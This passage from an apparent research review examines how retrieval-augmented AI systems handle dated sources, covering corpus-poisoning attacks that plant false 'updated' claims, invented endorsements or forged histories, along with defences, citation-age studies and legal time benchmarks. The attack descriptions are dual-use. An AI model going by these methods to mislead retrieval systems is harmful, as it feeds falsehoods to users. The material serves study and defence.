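PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, normally plants five texts per question, enough to outnumber the genuine ones. The four models, which range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, are now old.

A claimed update can mean that the world has changed or that older sources were wrong. Only the second is possible for some of the questions, because they concern facts that cannot have changed. For example, Uruguay hosted and won the first football World Cup in 1930, but after reading a planted text, GPT-4o-mini answered that Brazil did. An unsupported statement from an anonymous source gives no reason to believe that earlier accounts were mistaken.

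### Authority and invented reasons

Later attacks made the claimed update more elaborate. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack whose texts combine recent dates with invented endorsements from institutions. The texts also cover every element of the question, so that they match it closely without copying it. AuthChain succeeded on 74% to 90% of questions across six models and the same three datasets.

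A separate experiment tested the endorsements and dates on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. The researchers changed the correct answer in a genuine document to a false one, then compared this plain version with one that also had an endorsement and a recent date. When three quarters of the documents were correct, the models gave the false answer this often:

| Model | Plain false document | With endorsement and recent date |
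|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 46.1% |

The effect is large, but the experiment always added the endorsement and the date together. Either could have produced most of it.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a story about why the answer changed. The text presents the old answer as formerly standard, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree with the new one. On four small models, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. It beat the strongest competing attack by 1 to 11 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied with it in the other.

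These margins are weak evidence that the story helps. Each attack ran once, possibly on a different sample of questions, and the collection for Natural Questions contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. Asking for 25 institutions instead of five made little difference. Lu and colleagues did not test the text without its story or explain why the models believed it.

The attack texts in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) present the true answer as the accepted historical record instead of disputing it. They then introduce a correction based on the kinds of source that the target system's outputs describe as trustworthy. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, this attack succeeded on 82% of questions in each of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, compared with 65% and 49% for CorruptRAG. On MS MARCO it succeeded less often than CorruptRAG, at 40% compared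 with 60%. An update can therefore be persuasive without openly denying the true answer. However, the texts were also revised repeatedly until they convinced another model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Forged histories in knowledge graphs

Some RAG systems don't give the reader model the original passages directly. GraphRAG, for example, extracts people, things and the relations between them, then stores these in a network called a knowledge graph. It also groups closely connected items into communities and summarises each one. A local search looks for individual items related to the question, while a global search ranks the community summaries.

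*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack designed for such systems. The attacker writes a forged history that starts with an invented earlier state of knowledge, moves on to the true fact and ends with the false claim, which has the latest date. The table gives average success rates over three datasets. In this comparison, PoisonedRAG used five texts per question and the other attacks used one.

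| System | KEPo | CorruptRAG | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 72% | 54% | 40% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 32% | 19% | 11% |
| LightRAG, local search | 65% | 58% | 33% |
| LightRAG, global search | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| Ordinary RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last row suggests that the chronology mainly helps the false claim enter the graph. KEPo outperforms the other two attacks when the system first converts the text into a graph, but it only matches them in ordinary RAG, where the reader model receives the whole planted text, including its dates and order of events. If a forged history were unusually persuasive, KEPo should outperform them there too.

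The conversion plausibly explains this. KEPo's history mentions the true fact and connects it step by step to the false claim, so the graph builder can attach the claim to items that a search on the topic will find. CorruptRAG's text contains few relations besides the claim. Chen and colleagues argue that such texts form small, isolated groups, which rank low in a search.

They also give a mathematical argument based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. The perplexity of a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) is p^(−1/n), where p is the text's probability given what is already known. A false claim is surprising right after the true fact, but less so after several steps that lead up to it, so the average surprise per token falls. This assumes that the steps are easier to predict than the claim, and the graph systems do not necessarily rank items by perplexity.

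Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the history. In a local search with LightRAG on questions about old novels, success fell from 63% to 45% when they removed the steps leading up to the true fact, to 47% when they removed the steps from the true fact to the false claim, and to 37% when they removed both. The loss is not simply due to removing a date, because the false claim still came with a recent, dated source. It could partly be due to length, since success in another of their tests rose quickly as texts grew towards 100 words, and removing both sets of steps cuts about 40 to 60 words.

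### Separating recency from the rest

None of these results shows how much of the attacks' success is due to recency. The texts also dismiss the true answer, repeat the question, name authorities or give reasons, and a model might respond to any of these.

The most direct test for CorruptRAG deletes one word at a time. Two of the words concern time and two concern truth. Each cell gives the success rates with GPT-4o-mini, first for the fixed wording and then for the rewritten version.

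| Word deleted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% / 95% | 98% / 97% | 92% / 96% |
| "outdated" | 92% / 94% | 96% / 97% | 90% / 93% |
| "latest" | 91% / 95% | 96% / 98% | 90% / 95% |
| "incorrect" | 93% / 94% | 99% / 99% | 93% / 96% |
| "correct" | 94% / 97% | 98% / 96% | 92% / 95% |

Deleting a time word from the fixed version lowered success by 2 to 6 points. Deleting one of the other words lowered it by at most 4 points and sometimes raised it slightly. The time words may matter a little more, but the test cannot show how much update framing matters as a whole, because Zhang and colleagues never deleted both "latest" and "outdated" from the same text. Every version still called the true answer outdated or referred to the latest data.

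Moving the question from the start of the fixed text to the end, a change unrelated to time, had a much larger effect. Success fell from 97% to 78% on Natural Questions, from 98% to 85% on HotpotQA and from 92% to 75% on MS MARCO. The retriever found the texts at least as often as before, so the loss came from how the reader model handled them.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested denial more thoroughly. Their attack states the false answer, names the true one and explains why readers should reject it. They then changed one part at a time and tested the results on four models. The averages over models and datasets are:

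| Version of the text | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75% |
| Denial reduced to one sentence | 71% |
| Correction that doesn't name the true answer | 67% |
| No denial | 58% |

Denial adds about 17 points, and a single sentence produces most of that gain. The test doesn't fully separate denial from recency, because the complete version presents the true answer as an error in earlier sources, which also frames the false claim as an update. But the version without denial still succeeded on 58% of questions. Much of the danger seems to come from models believing a confident, relevant passage, whether or not it claims to be new.

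### Newer models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also compared five attacks on eight models, using the rewritten version of CorruptRAG. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. These are average success rates over the three datasets for the four models they class as frontier models:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
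| Prompt injection | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| AuthChain | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| DenialRAG | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| CorruptRAG | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |

The results for GPT-5.5 are the best hint so far that update framing has an effect of its own. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG both repeat the question and dismiss the true answer. The clearest difference is that CorruptRAG appeals to newer data, while DenialRAG argues that the true answer was a mistake. CorruptRAG succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 but had no such advantage against GPT-4o. The texts also differ in length and style, so this is not a controlled comparison.

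Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its memory to reject a claim that a known fact is false, but not a claim that the fact has since changed. This fits both GPT-5.5's results and the averages across groups of models. CorruptRAG's success was only 12 points lower on the four frontier models than on the four cheaper ones, while DenialRAG's was 30 points lower. However, PoisonedRAG's success was also only 12 points lower, and it doesn't present its false claims as updates.

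The scoring may overstate the danger because it counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions that answer only to reject it.

Success rates also vary so much between studies that they are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues reported 85% to 89% for the rewritten CorruptRAG text on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36% to 57%. Differences in the questions, the scoring and the reader's prompt could all contribute. Zhang and colleagues instructed the reader to answer from the retrieved texts, and Ahmed and colleagues found that such an instruction made models follow outdated guidance much more often.

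There appear to be no published results for these attacks on GPT-6 models or Claude Fable. Their resistance to misleading collection dates is weak evidence that they would resist these attacks, because Oh and colleagues' prompts also contained accurate revision dates that were enough to correct the misleading ones, and a planted text comes with no such check.

### Attacks that change only a date

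No published attack appears to forge only a timestamp. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, come closest with a benchmark that includes pages presenting old claims as republished in 2026. The benchmark also attributes these pages to unreliable sources, so it changes the date and the source together. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) varies timestamps, placing them before or after the end of a model's training data, but to test robustness rather than as an attack.

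Chiang and Lee's date swaps are therefore the best evidence of what a forged date could do, and they suggest that forged dates would work best on topics where a model doesn't already lean toward one answer. Those experiments put the passages directly in the prompt, but a real attacker would also need the search system to accept the forged date, which depends on where the system gets its dates.

Forged dates could also undermine a defence against outdated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed and colleagues reranked passages by date to keep outdated guidance away from the reader model. With accurate dates, this reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The reranker could favour the outdated guidance if the dates were incorrect.

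The cleanest evidence on the effect of wording still comes from Ahmed and colleagues' "most current" label, which clearly increased errors in one of two small models. A full test would take one false text and independently vary its date field, whether it is framed as an update, and whether it denies the true answer. It would also include questions about facts that never change.

### Defences

Several defences fail because they target instructions rather than false claims. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check each retrieved text for explicit instructions. It caught 83% to 96% of the prompt-injection texts, but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts on Natural Questions and none on the other two datasets, because CorruptRAG's texts contain false statements but no instructions. For the same reason, telling the reader model to ignore instructions in the retrieved material had almost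 no effect. Chen and colleagues tried similar defences against KEPo in GraphRAG's global search, and none lowered its success by more than 0.6 points.

Adding correct evidence is a partial defence. Zhang and colleagues added five texts with the true answer for each question and doubled the number of texts passed to the model. CorruptRAG's success rate fell from 92–98% to 72–81%, while PoisonedRAG's fell to 1–17%. A single text that describes the opposing evidence as outdated can apparently still mislead the model when correct texts outnumber it, while a plain false statement usually cannot. The defence is impractical because an operator who already knew the right answers would not need to search for them.

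Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five more general defences:

- Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search.
- InstructRAG tells the reader model to assess the retrieved texts critically.
- TrustRAG removes texts that seem to conflict with the model's knowledge or with other texts.
- RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of texts and then takes a vote.
- AstuteRAG asks the model to reconcile the texts with what it remembers.

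The table shows CorruptRAG's average success rate over the three datasets under each defence.

| Model | None | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 73% | 72% | 72% | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 79% | 50% | 67% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 74% | 29% | 61% | 18% | 65% |
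| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 82% | 24% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 49% | 14% | 36% | 11% | 49% |

Voting is the most consistent defence, because a single planted text can influence only one group. Critical instructions worked much better on the newer models than on the two small open ones. AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.2 but barely affected it on DeepSeek. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.5, the model on which CorruptRAG had its clearest lead over the other attacks.

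These figures also don't show how many genuine updates the defences would block, because Zhurekbay and colleagues measured only how often the attacks succeeded, on questions that the system already answered correctly. When Osei becomes mayor of Eastmere, the first article to report it will contradict every older page and the model's own memory, just as a planted text would. A majority vote would reject the article, and so might a model that favours its memory over retrieved text.

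## What deployed AI search systems cite, and where their dates come from

Outsiders cannot change the dates inside a commercial AI search service, but they can check the age of the pages it links to. The most useful comparison with ordinary search is *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto. The researchers sent Google and three AI systems with web search 200 questions asking for product rankings, 100 about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. They took up to ten links per question and tried to extract a date from each page.

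| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

The median page cited by each of the three AI systems was newer than the median page Google returned, but these medians leave out every page without a usable date. For cars, that was 519 of Google's 932 pages, more than half, so Google's true median could be almost anything. Nothing suggests that the undated pages were unusually new, though, so the AI systems probably did cite newer pages.

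The systems also cited different kinds of pages. On a separate set of 300 electronics questions, forums and social media made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. The AI systems cited more independent media and review sites than Google did. If reviews tend to be newer than forum threads, a system that favoured reviews would cite newer pages even if it ignored dates.

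It is unclear which version of Claude produced these figures. The paper names Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the numbers match those in an earlier paper by the same group, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its models.

### Counts without a comparison

Other studies measure the age of cited pages without comparing them with ordinary search results. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, found a median age of 5.1 months for Claude's citations, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. They work for Discovered Labs, a company that helps clients appear in AI answers, and their questions concern the markets of 19 business-software firms. The medians are based on about 101,000 citations with usable dates, out of about two million collected.

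Their results also show that such counts can mislead. Among pages on the same website, older pages had more citations than newer ones in the months before April 2026, but fewer in April. A likely reason is that older pages had more time to collect citations in those earlier months, whereas nearly all the pages were available throughout April.

*URL Freshness in LLM-Generated Answers* (Bhan, 2025) reports a "clear recency bias" in OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, but its figures are too incomplete to support that conclusion. Bhan, who runs Search Atlas, which sells search-optimisation software, recovered dates for only 10,329 of 90,000 sampled citations. Bhan also reports a total of 21,412 dated pages with and without web search, but the counts for the two conditions sum to 14,681.

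The age of the cited pages depends heavily on how time-sensitive the question is. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work for a Beijing company, studied Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen, using about 98,000 citations with dates. The median cited page was 18 days old for the most time-sensitive group of questions, 52 days for the middle group and 101 days for the least time-sensitive.

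Part of this difference may come from the subjects, since a page about a new product can't be older than the product. But even among pages from the same website, those cited for the most time-sensitive questions were about 45 days newer on average than those cited for the least time-sensitive, which is the right direction under the odds model.

Once a page was on the list of sources, its age made little difference to how closely the answer followed it. The rank correlation between age and closeness was −0.009, although the pages that answers followed most closely were somewhat newer than the others (73 days old against 87). These figures pool different questions, so they could hide a preference about age on some questions.

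### What can make a citation list young

A reader model with no preference for recent pages could still cite mostly recent ones. The search index may contain few old pages, or a filter may remove them before they reach the model. And if the number of pages about a topic doubles every year, half of them are always less than a year old, so a system that picked pages at random would cite pages with a median age of about a year.

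To separate these causes, a researcher has to see which pages the model read but did not cite. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, came close to this by putting 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through OpenAI's programming interface. The interface returns the searches that the model wrote and the pages they found, as well as the final citations. (The questions were originally written for a client of the authors' monitoring platform, and ChatGPT's consumer app may behave differently.)

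Every page the model cited came from its own searches. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three, mostly from near the top of the search results. Chen and Koudas measured how well different factors predicted which pages it cited, using McFadden's R², which is zero when the factors don't help predict its choices and approaches 100% for perfect predictions. A page's rank in the search results alone scored 26.8%. Adding all the page's other measured features, including how well it matched the question and the searches, raised the score only to 32.5%.

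This makes a strong recency preference in the final choice unlikely, although the search ranking may itself favour new pages. The model can also favour recent material before it compares any passages, by adding the current year to its searches. It did so in 23% of searches, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A search for "best fibre internet 2026" is likely to find pages that mention 2026, including old pages whose publishers have only changed the year in the title.

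Page age had a small and inconsistent relationship with citations across ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Among pages on the same website, those one standard deviation older received 5.1% fewer citations, a result that passed four of five robustness tests. In a second collection, about business software, they received 2.8% fewer, and the result passed only one test.

Chen and Koudas also found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's searches returned were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches. The gap between AI citations and Google results in the Toronto comparison may therefore come largely from differences between the search systems. The gap is not good evidence that reader models choose the newer of two pages, as they did in Chiang and Lee's experiments.

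### Where a page's date comes from

These studies mostly rely on dates that publishers supply, but they don't all use the same one. Chen, Wang and colleagues preferred the publication date when a page also had a modification date, while Chen and Koudas accepted either. A 2019 article that an editor rewrote last month could count as seven years old in one study and one month old in the other.

A search engine can draw on several kinds of evidence:

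| Evidence | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible date, such as "Last updated 5 June" | Publisher | The publisher can change it without changing the text |
| "datePublished" and "dateModified" in structured data, which is information in the page's code for machines to read | Publisher | The same, and it may disagree with the visible date |
| "lastmod" in a sitemap, a list of a site's pages for crawlers | Publisher, often through its software | The software may give every page the current date |
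| The crawler's first visit | Search engine | The page may be much older than the visit |
| Copies saved on different visits | Search engine | They show that the text changed between two visits, but not exactly when |

In its guidance on byline dates, Google asks publishers to show a clearly labelled date and to make the structured data match it. It also advises them to minimise other dates on the page if its systems pick the wrong one. Google combines several pieces of evidence to estimate when a page was published or significantly updated, because any one of them can be wrong.

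Google uses sitemap dates to decide when to revisit a page. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* says the company uses these dates only if they are "consistently and verifiably" accurate, which it can check against the page's last modification. *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) warned that Google would eventually stop believing a site that reported a change yesterday on a page that last changed seven years ago. Gary Illyes of Google described this trust as all or nothing, according to Search Engine Journal.

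Wrong dates are common and not necessarily dishonest. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap* reports that Microsoft's Bing found sitemap dates were correct in 79% of cases and incorrect in 18%. It also quotes a Google representative complaining that some publishing software stamps the current time on every page.

The crawler's own records are harder for a publisher to manipulate. The date of the first visit proves that the page existed by then, though the date of the latest visit doesn't indicate how old the content is, as Oh and colleagues' example of the hockey player showed. If a page is dated March 2026 but a crawler found it in 2022, the date is false or refers to a later version, and saved copies can show which. A publisher could still get a new first-visit date by moving an old article to a new address, unless the search engine recognised the text.

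### New dates on old text

Publishers were putting new dates on old articles long before AI search. In 2017, Search Engine Roundtable covered a complaint that Fast Company was doing this, and mentioned similar 2013 reports about the BBC and USA Today. Google (2019) told publishers "don't artificially freshen a story" without adding significant information or having another compelling reason. In later guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google asks site owners whether they are changing dates to make pages "seem fresh" when the content is substantially the same.

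On-Page.ai, a company that sells a tool for updating web pages, tried to measure the practice in *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date* (2026). It found 89 pages among the first-page Google results for 50 search terms that claimed an update within the past year and had a usable earlier copy in the Internet Archive. It compared each page with its earlier copy sentence by sentence.

| Share of sentences with substantive changes | Pages | Pages cited by Google's AI Overview |
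|---|---|---|
| Under 2% ("date-only") | 41 | 24 (59%) |
| 2% to 10% ("cosmetic") | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Over 10% ("genuine") | 35 | 18 (51%) |

One guide to savings accounts had five different modification dates between May and July 2026, each with the time 11:00:50. Of its 137 sentences, 134 stayed the same between a copy from 16 July and the check later that month. In the other three, the only change was from "as of July 10" to "as of July 17".

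The true date-only share could be lower than 46%, which On-Page.ai presents as a minimum. Its comparison ignored changes to bare numbers and short table cells, so a savings guide with new interest rates in its tables could count as unchanged. An editor may also have rechecked a page and found nothing to correct, which would make a new review date useful information. Seven of the nine health pages fell into the date-only group, and such rechecks might explain some of them.

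The data can't support the company's further conclusion that changing the date "appears to work" for visibility in AI answers. With so few pages, the true citation rate for pages where only the date changed could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for genuinely updated pages to 29 points higher. Even equal rates would not show that the new dates led to any citations, because both groups may have been cited for their content. A proper test would change the dates on a random selection of pages and leave the others alone.

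In On-Page.ai's study, AI Overviews cited pages with newer displayed dates, with a median age of 250 days against 346 for pages they did not cite. But the difference was not statistically significant when pages were compared within the same search term. The study also does not show that any publisher changed a date to attract AI search.

A search engine that keeps old copies of pages could detect many that haven't changed, but this would protect the reader model only if the result affected the ranking or the date given to the model. Anthropic's definition of its "page_age" field, for example, does not specify whether the date comes from the publisher's label or from a crawler that detected a change in the text. Chen and Koudas took page ages from the pages themselves, so their results don't show which dates, if any, reached ChatGPT's model.

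## Whether favouring newer passages improves accuracy

Favouring newer passages raises accuracy on questions whose answers have recently changed. It can lower accuracy on questions about the past, where the right passage is often older, and on questions about facts that never change. The overall effect of a fixed bonus for newness therefore depends on what people ask. In An and colleagues' tests, TempRALM's recency score raised accuracy on changing facts by less than it lowered accuracy on unchanging ones. By their figures, the score raises overall accuracy only if more than about 57% of questions concern facts that change.

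### Questions about current facts

Vu and colleagues' FreshPrompt (2023) was an early method of showing a model search results with their dates. Some later researchers also put dates in the prompt and added instructions for using them. Others used dates to choose which passages to give the reader model.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches. They used software to find sentences that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024, and a small language model screened out edits that did not change the facts. For each remaining edit, another model wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer, and the two versions of the sentence served as evidence. The experiments use 10,000 of the resulting 96,124 questions.

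Each prompt included the current date, the time each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. The table compares two prompts with four passages each. The first has the current passage and three similar passages that don't contain the answer. The second replaces one of those three with an outdated passage.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
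|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 4.6% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 5.2% | 68.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2% | 4.1% | 53.7% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty instead of answering. One outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 points, even though the prompt contained the right answer, both dates and an instruction to prefer current information. The newer version is always correct in this benchmark, so a stronger preference for newer passages would have made these models more accurate. All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

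The order of the passages mattered about as much. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B answered 90.1% of questions correctly with the current one first and 75.1% with it last. Qwen did better with the current passage last, scoring 70.0%, compared with 42.1% when it came first. FreshPrompt's order, which puts the newest result last, would therefore have helped Qwen and hurt Llama.

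Ouyang and colleagues also built a search engine for current and old versions of the articles. They compared ordinary keyword matching with a version that lowers a document's score as it ages.

| Search method | Current document in the top five | Outdated document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Keyword matching with an age penalty | 70.2% | 49.5% |

The penalty removed many outdated documents, but it also pushed the current document out of the top five in about 17% of searches, probably because it promotes recent documents about other subjects. *When Old Facts Return* gives the same explanation for a similar result with 130 facts about software. There, sorting the retrieved statements by when the system had stored them cut outdated answers from 36.1% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8% because the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions.

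Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, models that received only an outdated document often gave a confident wrong answer. When the search found neither the outdated nor the current version, they more often responded that they didn't know. An age penalty may therefore be better suited to a medical service, where an outdated answer could be dangerous, than to a general search engine.

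### Questions about a past date

Law offers the clearest cases in which the newest text is the wrong one to use, because courts often decide disputes under the rules in force when the events happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* gives this example. On 3 March 2017, a police officer in Germany stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty, but the officer deliberately doesn't ask for a judge's order. The question is whether the officer's order was lawful.

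1. On that day, section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure required a judge's order unless delay would endanger the investigation.
2. A judge was available, so there was no such danger, and the order was unlawful.
3. A new version took effect on 24 August 2017. It lets the police order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving. Under this version, the order would have been lawful.

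A model that receives both versions and follows the newer one will get the answer wrong, even if it reads that version perfectly.

In another example from the benchmark, the newer version of the law is the right one. A tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until 1 January 2025, but since then an email has been enough. In both examples, the right version is the one in force on the date of the events.

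The benchmark has 312 questions on six German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 candidate questions, and legal experts rejected more than half. Of the final questions, 115 depend on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended. Another 113 require an older version of one provision, and 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

The researchers tested each model without documents, with web search, and with two purpose-built retrieval systems. Both systems extract the date from the question and discard every version of the law that was not in force on that date. One then searches the remaining provisions by similarity to the question, while the other lets the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often each model reached a fully correct legal conclusion.

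| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, similarity search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, GPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| One older provision, GPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| One older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
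| One older provision, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% | 44.2% |
| Several provisions, GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2% | 64.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 29.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

These figures overstate the models' accuracy, since many of the questions have only two possible answers and a guess would often be right. Without documents, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any of the 115 questions about recent amendments. With the date filter, they did so for 46% to 51%. The scores without documents may be slightly too low for some models, because they were instructed to answer only from supplied legal texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions about one older provision.

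Systems with the date filter beat web search in every row, but dates may not account for the whole difference. These systems searched a clean collection of statutes, while a web search may not find an old version. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions, so the researchers took theirs from a private website. They report, however, that removing the filter substantially lowered accuracy on a subset of questions. They also call their evidence for a recency bias in the models "mixed".

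Similar benchmarks now exist for other countries. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) covers French tax law and calls the error in the blood-sample case "current-law substitution". Its collection also includes provisions that Parliament has passed but that take effect as late as 2031. A system that always picked the newest version could apply one of these before it was in force, so favouring newer passages can also fail on questions about current law.

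*NitiBench+* (2026) has 1,670 items from three Thai courts and links every cited provision to the version in force on the day of the decision. The German benchmark uses a different date, and the choice can matter when courts decide old disputes under a new code, as in Huang and colleagues' Chinese cases.

### Facts that stay the same and statements that return

For questions about facts that never change, preferring newer passages causes errors when the newer passage comes from a worse source or matches the question less well.

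Favouring newer passages also causes errors when an old statement reappears after the fact has changed. *When Old Facts Return* tested this by giving a system the old value of each software fact, then the new value, then the old statement again word for word. This could happen if an AI agent reopened an outdated file. The new value is still correct, but the old one has the latest timestamp.

| Method | Accuracy after the change | Accuracy after the old statement returns |
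|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Retrieval sorted by latest statement | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Memory that replaces a value when a different one arrives | 98.5% | 10.8% |
| The same memory, with a rule against restoring old values | – | 97.7% |

The rule in the last row worked because no fact in the test had really changed back. Suppose a project's settings file gives a time limit of 30 seconds, then 60, then 30 again. Someone may have reopened an old copy, in which case the limit is still 60, or the developers may have undone their change, in which case it is 30. The values and their order are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these can't be right both times. The method also needs separate evidence that a change took place, such as a record of the developers' decision.

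The 97.7% is probably also too high because Neeraj Yadav, the paper's author, works for a company that sells memory software and tested the rule on the same cases that had revealed the problem. The finding that "latest wins" fails is more reliable, because the failure follows directly from the order of the statements. A publisher who puts a new date on an old page creates the same problem for a search engine.

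### How a time-aware retriever combines date and text

A retriever can avoid some of these errors by comparing a passage's date with the date in the question instead of today's date. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* describes a system that does this after deciding whether a question is current, historical or timeless. Suppose someone asks who chaired Eastmere's planning committee in 2023. The system handles this historical question in four steps:

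1. It sets a target date. If the question names only a year, the target is 15 June of that year.
2. It finds the distance δ, in days, between the target and the nearest date in the passage. The distance is zero if the passage states a period that includes the target, such as "from 2021 to 2024".
3. It turns the distance into a time score between 0 and 1, **g = max(0, 1 − δ / max(90, 365.25w))**, where w is the width of the accepted date window in years.
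4. It combines this with the text similarity s, also between 0 and 1, as **f = 0.6s + 0.4gs + b**. Here b is a bonus of up to 0.25 for words that the passage shares with the question.

Take a window width of one year and two passages with the same bonus b, which can then be left out.

| Passage date | Text similarity s | Distance δ | Time score g | Combined score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2023 | 0.70 | 73 days | 0.80 | 0.42 + 0.224 = 0.644 |
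| 2 April 2024 | 0.90 | 292 days | 0.20 | 0.54 + 0.072 = 0.612 |

The 2023 passage ranks higher despite its weaker text match. But since g lies between 0 and 1, the score before the bonus lies between 0.6s and s. A passage with a perfect date therefore still ranks lower if its similarity is less than 60% of its competitor's.

When every passage in a collection has a date label, the system can instead use f = g + 0.01s + b. The two passages then score 0.807 and 0.209 before the bonus, and the text match hardly affects the score.

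For current questions, the time score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over ten years, so a four-year-old page gets 0.6. The system then keeps the passages that share the most words with the question and sorts them from newest to oldest. Among passages that match about equally well, the newest ranks first, regardless of how slowly the fact changes or how poor the source is.

The researchers compared this system with three simpler ones. All four used a small model that copies its answer from the text, so the results are about retrieval, not how a language model weighs dates. The first two columns of figures show how often each system gave the exact answer. The last shows how often the selected sentence contained the answer, because no system answered more than 1% of those questions exactly.

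| Ranking method | 77 generated questions | 193 questions about six subjects | 500 questions from TimeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match only | 64.9% | 33.2% | 26.0% |
| Penalty that grows with distance from the year asked about | 66.2% | 35.8% | 23.4% |
| Filter of two years either side | 93.5% | 68.4% | 27.0% |
| Adaptive Temporal Retrieval | 94.8% | 76.2% | 29.6% |

On the first two sets, removing passages from the wrong years helped far more than a gradual penalty, although the comparison is not exact because the penalty system also lacked the reranker that the others used. The adaptive window added little, since fixing it at two years either side changed none of the scores on those sets. The full system's lead over the simple filter on the second set may therefore come from its date-first formula, which the simple filter did not use.

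The benefit of dates nearly disappeared on TimeQA, whose passages come from real Wikipedia pages. The stored date in the generated sets is the date of the fact, but in TimeQA it is the first date in the passage, often somebody's birth year, or 1 January 1970 if the passage has no date. Filtering by these dates can remove the right paragraph.

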